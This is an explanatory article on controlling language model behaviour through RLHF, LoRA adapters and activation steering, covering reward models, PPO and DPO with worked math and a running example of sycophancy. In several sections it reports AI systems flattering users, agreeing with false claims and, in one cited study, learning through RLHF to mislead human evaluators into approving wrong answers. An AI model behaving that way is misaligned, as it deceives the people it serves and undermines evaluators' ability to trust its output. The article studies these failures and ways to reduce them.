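# RLHF, adapters and activation steering as ways of controlling language model behaviour

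## Three ways to change what a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chat assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests rather than just continue the text. Much of this training uses human judgements about which of two replies is better, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original network and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. Activation steering changes the network's intermediate results while it generates text, but leaves the network itself unchanged.

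RLHF, adapters and activation steering are harder to compare than people often assume when they treat them as rival methods, because the three terms refer to different aspects of changing a model's behaviour. Understanding which aspect each term refers to requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally.

### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the kind of network behind most current chat models. Each token has its own row in an embedding matrix, a vector of *d* numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. This description goes back to *A Mathematical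 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Every layer makes two additions. An attention block adds a weighted mix of information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the token's own vector and adds the result. With $x_i^l$ for the vector of token *i* after layer *l*:

$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{mid})$$

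After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

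The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. They stay the same for every prompt and user until someone trains the model again. Activations are the vectors the model computes as it processes a prompt, one per token at each layer, and they depend on the input. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers in the stream. A single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds almost 17 million, and the model has many such matrices.

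Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are, setting normalisation aside, a linear function of the sum of those outputs. Activation steering adds another vector to that sum at some layer. The vector also changes the input of every later layer, and this effect is not linear. Nobody can predict it from the vector alone, which is one reason why steering needs testing on actual replies.

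### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The weights get most of their content from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts them to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how one responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

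Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for the first part of that difference. It trains the model on prompts paired with good replies, using the same loss as pretraining, which raises the probability of those replies token by token. A model trained this way to follow requests is called instruction-tuned. RLHF usually comes afterwards. Annotators compare replies, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert points out that RLHF works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

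Lambert describes much of this later training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has. He thinks the description fits light training recipes better than the heavy reinforcement learning now common for frontier models. Where the description fits, it is less surprising that a small adapter or even a single added vector can change behaviour, since the change only has to select among things the model can already do.

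Prompting changes only the model's input, not its weights or computation. The user writes an instruction or puts a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting). This requires no training or access to the model's internals, and the effect lasts only while the text is in the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks: results depend on phrasing and the order of the examples, and the instructions take up limited context. Prompting is still the baseline for judging other methods. A method that needs graphics processors, training data or access to activations is worth using only if it does something that well-written instructions do not.

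### Measuring how far a model has moved

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The reference model is the frozen model from which training or steering starts. The usual measure of the drift between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy *P* and a reference *Q* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

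Suppose a user makes a mistake and the model can only agree or correct the user. The reference model does each 50% of the time. After training, the policy corrects the user 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. The direction matters, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. The starting point also matters. If the reference model had corrected the user only 1% of the time, the divergence at 90% would be 3.82.

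RLHF normally subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy close to the reference model. Since KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of replies, researchers can also compute it for a steered or prompted model and compare very different interventions on one scale. It measures the size of a change but not its kind, so raising the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds only about 0.014.

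### Signal, form and time

RLHF means training a model on human comparisons of replies, whichever of its parameters change as a result. LoRA means adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, whatever the purpose of the training. Steering means changing activations during generation, wherever the steering vector comes from.

The same training signal can be applied to a model in different ways. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models for warmth through LoRA adapters, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which updates all the weights. Warmth rose along a comparable path in GPT-4o and the open models, although the models differ, so this was not a controlled comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning. Preference data can also train either adapters or steering vectors. Sidahmed,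 Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained both the reward model and the policy through LoRA adapters, with results on par with full RLHF. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced BiPO, a loss on preference pairs that trains a steering vector.

| | All weights | LoRA adapter | Change to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
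| Signal: example replies | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning of the adapter | Learned edits such as representation fine-tuning (ReFT) |
| Signal: preferences between replies | Standard RLHF | RLHF through adapters | Steering vector trained with BiPO |
| Time at which the change acts | Every reply after training | Every reply if merged into the weights, on demand if kept separate | Only while software applies the edit |

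The middle column has two entries for time because an adapter can be merged into the model once or scaled during generation. Sidahmed and colleagues added their trained reward-model adapters to the original matrices once, leaving no separate part. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on an overused figure of speech in model output, instead uses a coefficient to scale an adapter's contribution at generation time from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength). It tested this on only six Italian prompts, but the mechanism is general. A steering vector can be scaled in the same way. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), preference training fixes the vector's direction, and a separate factor sets its overall strength when the model runs.

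Many steering vectors are computed by subtracting averages, without a training loss, and the examples used need not concern the target behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reuses vectors that other researchers had extracted for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and applies them against excessive agreement. An experiment that compares an RLHF-trained model with a model steered this way therefore varies the signal, the form and the time together. If steering does worse, the cause may be the simpler signal rather than where the change was made.

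### A running example: agreeing with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it, is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with fact or sound judgement. A user asks how far Parliament is from the Opera House, given that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model offers a distance. To measure the tendency, Shapira and colleagues take prompts that carry a false view and average an agreement score *A*, which is 1 when the reply endorses the view and 0 otherwise:

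$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[A(x,y)]\big]$$

Errors that the model would make without any hint from the user do not count.

Preference training can cause sycophancy as well as reduce it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. People and reward models tended to favour truthful replies over sycophantic ones, but not reliably. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

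With preference training, a developer would collect pairs of replies in which annotators preferred the one that corrects the user to the one that agrees, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Ordinary comparison data may still favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues propose that the developer also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward.

To use an adapter, the developer would freeze the chat model, train only the added matrices on the same pairs or on sample corrections, and load those matrices whenever the model runs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) combines the two methods by using reinforcement learning to train an adapter.

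With steering, a researcher would record activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of the same prompts, average each set, and subtract the non-sycophantic average from the sycophantic one to get a vector that points towards sycophancy. During generation, software would multiply this vector by a negative steering coefficient and add the result to the activations at one layer, to steer the model away from sycophancy.

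### Six questions for each method

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for methods of this kind, including reliability, specificity, data efficiency and reversibility, and give ratings that they call indicative. Their scheme leaves out differences in raw performance, which a developer will want to know first. Six questions are enough to compare the methods: does the method produce the behaviour, what else changes, does the effect hold on new inputs, what resources does it need, who can apply it, and can anyone undo it?

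Judging whether a method changes a behaviour requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs before and after the intervention. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports lower sycophancy after steering in all 30 configurations, with larger drops where the starting rate was higher (a correlation of 0.75). The adapter run on Google's Gemma 3 4B in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* had less consistent results. On 100 validation items, the model was sycophantic on 31 at the first checkpoint, 23 at the second and 32 at the last, and the researchers kept the second. The models and tests differ between the two papers, so these results do not show that steering is the better method. A fair comparison would use the same model and test for both methods and include a prompted version of the model as a baseline. *PCA-guided Activation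 Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompted baseline, which places a few examples of the model resisting pressure from a user before the question.

Testing what else a method changes is harder, because nobody can list every other behaviour in advance. For sycophancy, one obvious check is whether the model still accepts valid corrections. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes between a model changing a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects and changing a wrong answer to a correct one. Only the first is a fault, but a model that never gave way would avoid that fault completely and be worse to work with. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar risk. Sycophancy can also be a side effect of changing something else. The warmth training described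 above targeted only tone, but it made models less reliable and more sycophantic.

An effect holds on new inputs if it persists when the topic, wording or length of the conversation changes. Shapira and colleagues note that a user may state a false view outright, imply it, or build it up over several turns. For example, "Why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" implies a false view without using the words "I believe". A method fitted and tested on prompts that begin with "I believe" could pass its test but fail on this question.

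A method can require data and computation before use, and extra computation for every reply. Lambert says that data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million kept open research groups away from RLHF. Few-shot prompting takes almost no data or computation to set up, but its examples lengthen every input.

The methods require different levels of access to the model. Anyone can write a prompt, but steering requires access to the activations, which in practice only the model's provider or someone running an open-weight model has. Fine-tuning through a provider's service falls in between. The researchers in the warmth experiment ran into the limits of such a service with GPT-4o. They could set a multiplier on the learning rate but could not see the rate itself, and they saved four checkpoints, compared with eight for the open models.

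A developer can undo a steering vector by no longer adding it, and can remove a separate adapter just as easily. Ostermann and colleagues consider full fine-tuning hard to reverse. A developer who kept the old weights can reload them, but that restores the whole previous model and offers no way to halve one trait while keeping the rest of the training.

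## Reward models: learning a score from human comparisons

To stop a model agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a developer could write a correction and fine-tune the model on it. This works whenever somebody can write a good reply. It works less well for tact, or for how much detail a worried reader wants, because people often recognise a better reply without being able to write or define the best one. Lambert traces RLHF to hard-to-specify problems of this kind. Comparisons help because an annotator only has to pick the better of two replies.

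A comparison only ranks replies, so the reward model supplies the number that reinforcement learning needs for every reply, including those nobody has compared.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

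$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reply that corrects the user scores 1.5 and the reply that goes along with the mistake scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the correction is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7.

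Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the chosen reply is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. The push on the two scores equals one minus the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.73 when the chosen reply is behind by 1 and less than 0.01 when it is ahead by 5. Because the push never reaches zero, a single pair on its own would drive the scores apart indefinitely. Disagreement between raters limits the gap. If 73% of them choose the correction and 27% choose the other reply, the average loss is lowest when the correction is ahead by about 1.

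Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare replies to the same prompt. So if a poem scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, the comparisons alone don't show that the poem is better. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes one option, which is to subtract the score of a fixed reference reply to the same prompt. The result is the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer the new reply to the reference.

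Bradley–Terry also assumes that all replies to a prompt lie on one scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It gives the same score gap of 1 whether every rater leans mildly towards A, choosing it 73% of the time, or 73% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

### Where the comparisons come from

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote ideal replies to about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage. For the reward model, they ranked replies to 33,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves.

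Each ranking covered between four and nine replies. A ranking of *K* replies contains *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 prompts must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

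The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers removed its unembedding matrix and trained it to output a single number instead. They then shifted the scores so that the replies written by contractors averaged zero.

Several decisions about the data affected what the reward model's score measured. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Over 96% of the data was in English, and most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. They acknowledge this and claim only to have fitted the model to a specific group's stated preferences.

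### From "raters prefer it" to "it is better"

A reward model predicts which reply a rater would choose, and developers use that prediction to judge which reply is better. This depends on four conditions, none of which holds fully. Raters must share a preference, and they must be able to tell which reply is better. They must also choose that reply for its quality rather than for its length or its agreement with the user. Finally, the reward model must learn the raters' reasons for choosing rather than features that happen to correlate with those reasons.

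InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement and shows that more effort removes some of the disagreement. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. However, discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion.

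These rates also limit how well any reward model can predict a single choice. If raters choose independently and agree 72.6% of the time, each sides with the majority in at most about 84% of cases, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single rater no more often than that. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on contractors whose choices they had trained on, and 69.6% on contractors left out of training. The small drop means the models had learned more than the habits of individuals, although all of these contractors had passed the same screening test.

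When people disagree because their tastes differ, there is no single right score to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any of the three subject areas. A larger model did not always do better, as the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three.

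In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. After RLHF, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on question answering and 18.3% on programming, while the model got no better at either task. People with more time or better tools might have done better, but most preference data also comes from people working quickly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned of a related problem. If the same raters supply the training data and judge the trained model, a good result shows that the model fits their ratings, but not that the ratings capture what matters.

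A bias towards long or list-formatted replies may come more from the reward model than from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite replies, changing one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest of the content as close as possible. It then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time and the list-formatted version higher 89.5% of the time. On jargon and on vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half the cases.

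Across all the features, human choices correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while the reward models' choices correlated clearly positively (+0.36). The difference probably comes from a mild skew in the training data. When only one of two replies used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, perhaps often for good reasons, and a reward model can lower its loss by treating the list itself as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on added pairs in which the padded or vague version was marked as worse, but this reduced average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

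### Do raters reward agreement?

For the running example, the important question is whether preference data teach sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

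Replies that matched the user's beliefs were modestly more likely to be preferred, as were truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6%, with the others held equal.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply, chosen from 4,096 attempts as the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time, though part of that is surely a fair penalty for explaining nothing. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got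 harder. This was a stress test, since ordinary preference data rarely contain such polished sycophantic replies.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question, separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded 41,783 examples from three data sets on how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a separate test, this grader matched human majority labels about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

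| Data set | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. In HH-RLHF, which both papers analysed, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The preference for agreement was stronger on Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The results seem to depend heavily on who the annotators are and what the developer asks them to judge. They weaken the claim that people simply like flattery, but a reward model trained mostly on cases where agreement was right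 could still learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so they could not test this.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On one benchmark, which measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, preference training lowered Tülu's score from 50.9% to 45.1%.

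This is the strongest evidence so far that sycophancy mostly starts earlier, but all three models learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it, which uses no separate reward model. The result may not carry over to training that optimises heavily for a learned score, where Shapira and colleagues argue that a small bias in the data can grow. The evidence on pretrained models with no further training is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce it.

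### AI judges, written principles and rubrics

Human comparisons are expensive, so for years developers have given part of the work to language models. The reward model for Claude 2, for instance, learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that began this line of work, a language model chooses between replies by following a written list of principles. People still decide what counts as good, but by writing the list rather than judging each pair.

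Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the classic comparison of AI and human raters in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They showed Google's PaLM 2 a prompt and two numbered replies, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Since the order of the replies affected the result, they repeated the question with the order reversed and took the average. They then trained one reward model on these AI labels and another on human labels, and trained a policy against each.

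People preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the supervised baseline 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue. The rates for the policy trained on human feedback were almost the same, at 73% and 64%. In direct comparisons, the two policies were about even. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

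Human and AI judges can have different biases even when their average results are equal. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic version of a reply about half the time, while AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy could therefore make it worse by replacing people with an AI judge.

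A rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to mark against, helps only if the criteria are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with an AI judge, using a rubric that promoted either one of 20 such values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rubrics promoting the values, 36.9% with rubrics promoting their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

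The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause this problem. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. So rubrics do not generally cause sycophancy, but a developer should read the criteria before training on them. Because the criteria are in plain text, a flaw in them is easier to find than a bias in the weights of a reward model.

A generative reward model reasons in writing about two replies and then names the better one, instead of outputting a score directly. Mahan and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 3.1 8B. Without special training, the model agreed with the labels in a preference data set 52% of the time when it answered at once and 68% of the time when it reasoned first. After training on the preference data, the best reasoning version reached 73.9%, level with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but on unfamiliar material trained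 generative models beat Bradley–Terry models by between 10% and 45%. In one example, a user asked for two sea animals, and the trained model chose the reply that named two over a fuller reply that named three. Reasoning first takes more computation, because the model has to generate text for every comparison.

### How accurate reward models are

Agreement with raters is a poor test of a reward model if the raters are unreliable, so newer benchmarks use replies whose quality researchers can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good reply above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

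The best of more than 100 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% on average. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic replies but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Its average was higher than that of much larger general models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

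*OSReward* (2026) tests AI judges on a harder kind of task, assessing how well other models operate a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. According to the paper, about 90% is a common threshold for using such judgements in training, and only the leading closed models come close to it.

A high benchmark score is not enough to choose a reward model for RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated well with results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished replies. In RLHF, however, the trained policy could turn out much worse if it and the reward model came from different model families, even when the reward model ranked at the top of the benchmark.

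## Training a model towards the reward

The reward model only scores replies, so a further stage of training is needed to make the language model, or policy, more likely to produce replies with high scores. If training maximised only the score, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. Developers usually don't want this, partly because the learned score is least reliable for replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. So they also penalise the policy for differing from the reference model.

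### The objective and its ideal solution

The standard objective is the average reward minus a multiple β of the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that this penalty keeps the policy among replies on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

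This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms under the fraction on the right do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, turns them into a probability distribution:

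$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. *Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π\*. This policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

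For example, three possible replies might have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers, exp(reward/β), are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which total 2.79. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Ideal at β = 1 | Ideal at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
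| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Halving β raises the reward by another 0.41 but nearly triples the drift. Reply B's reward is above the reference model's average, but the reply loses a little probability even at β = 1 because its multiplier of 2.72 is below the average multiplier of 2.79.

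Adding the same constant to every reward multiplies *Z* and the products by the same factor, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the resulting probabilities. The formula also shows that it is hard for this kind of training to make rare replies common. If all other replies have equal rewards, a reply that the reference model gives once in a million attempts needs a reward about 13.8β higher than theirs to reach a probability of 50%.

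In practice nobody can compute *Z*, because it is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. The training methods below avoid computing this sum in different ways.

### PPO: sampling, scoring and small steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the method behind InstructGPT. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it for reinforcement learning in general, including continuous control problems. For a language model, one round works like this:

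1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished reply. At every token, the software also subtracts β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Averaged over many replies, these subtractions add up to the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward a reply that starts this way usually earns. The advantage is how far the actual result exceeds that estimate. If replies beginning "Actually, the capital is Canberra" usually earn 1.2 and this one earns 1.5, the advantage is about 0.3.
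4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.
5. The updated policy writes new replies, and the round starts again.

The fourth step needs a limit, because the advantages describe the policy that wrote the replies and become misleading once the policy has changed a lot. With ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the following quantity, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives in its background section:

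$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has an advantage of 1. Once the token's probability has risen by 20%, the clipped term stays at 1.2, so further increases don't raise the objective. If its probability has instead halved, the minimum is the unclipped 0.5, so training can still correct the mistake by pushing the probability back up.

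Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from its own recent version, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains that total change because it always measures the policy's distance from the model that training started with.

PPO takes a lot of compute and memory because it uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and generates new text throughout training.

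### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the ideal policy for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The example with three replies confirms this. At β = 1, the logarithms of the ratio of ideal to reference probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each minus log *Z* = 1.03.

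The troublesome *Z* is the same for every reply to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, *Z* cancels when the expression above replaces the scores. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of the unknown ideal one, and to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it implies for the raters' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{chosen}\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{chosen}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{rejected}\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{rejected}\mid x)}\right)$$

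This is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio in place of the score. The policy acts as its own reward model.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference is 50%. To reach 73% at β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. If the chosen reply has 100 tokens and the whole change comes from raising its probability, each token's probability has to rise by only about 10% on average. At β = 1, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of only 2.7.

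The size of each update depends on how wrong the policy's implied ranking still is, so pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

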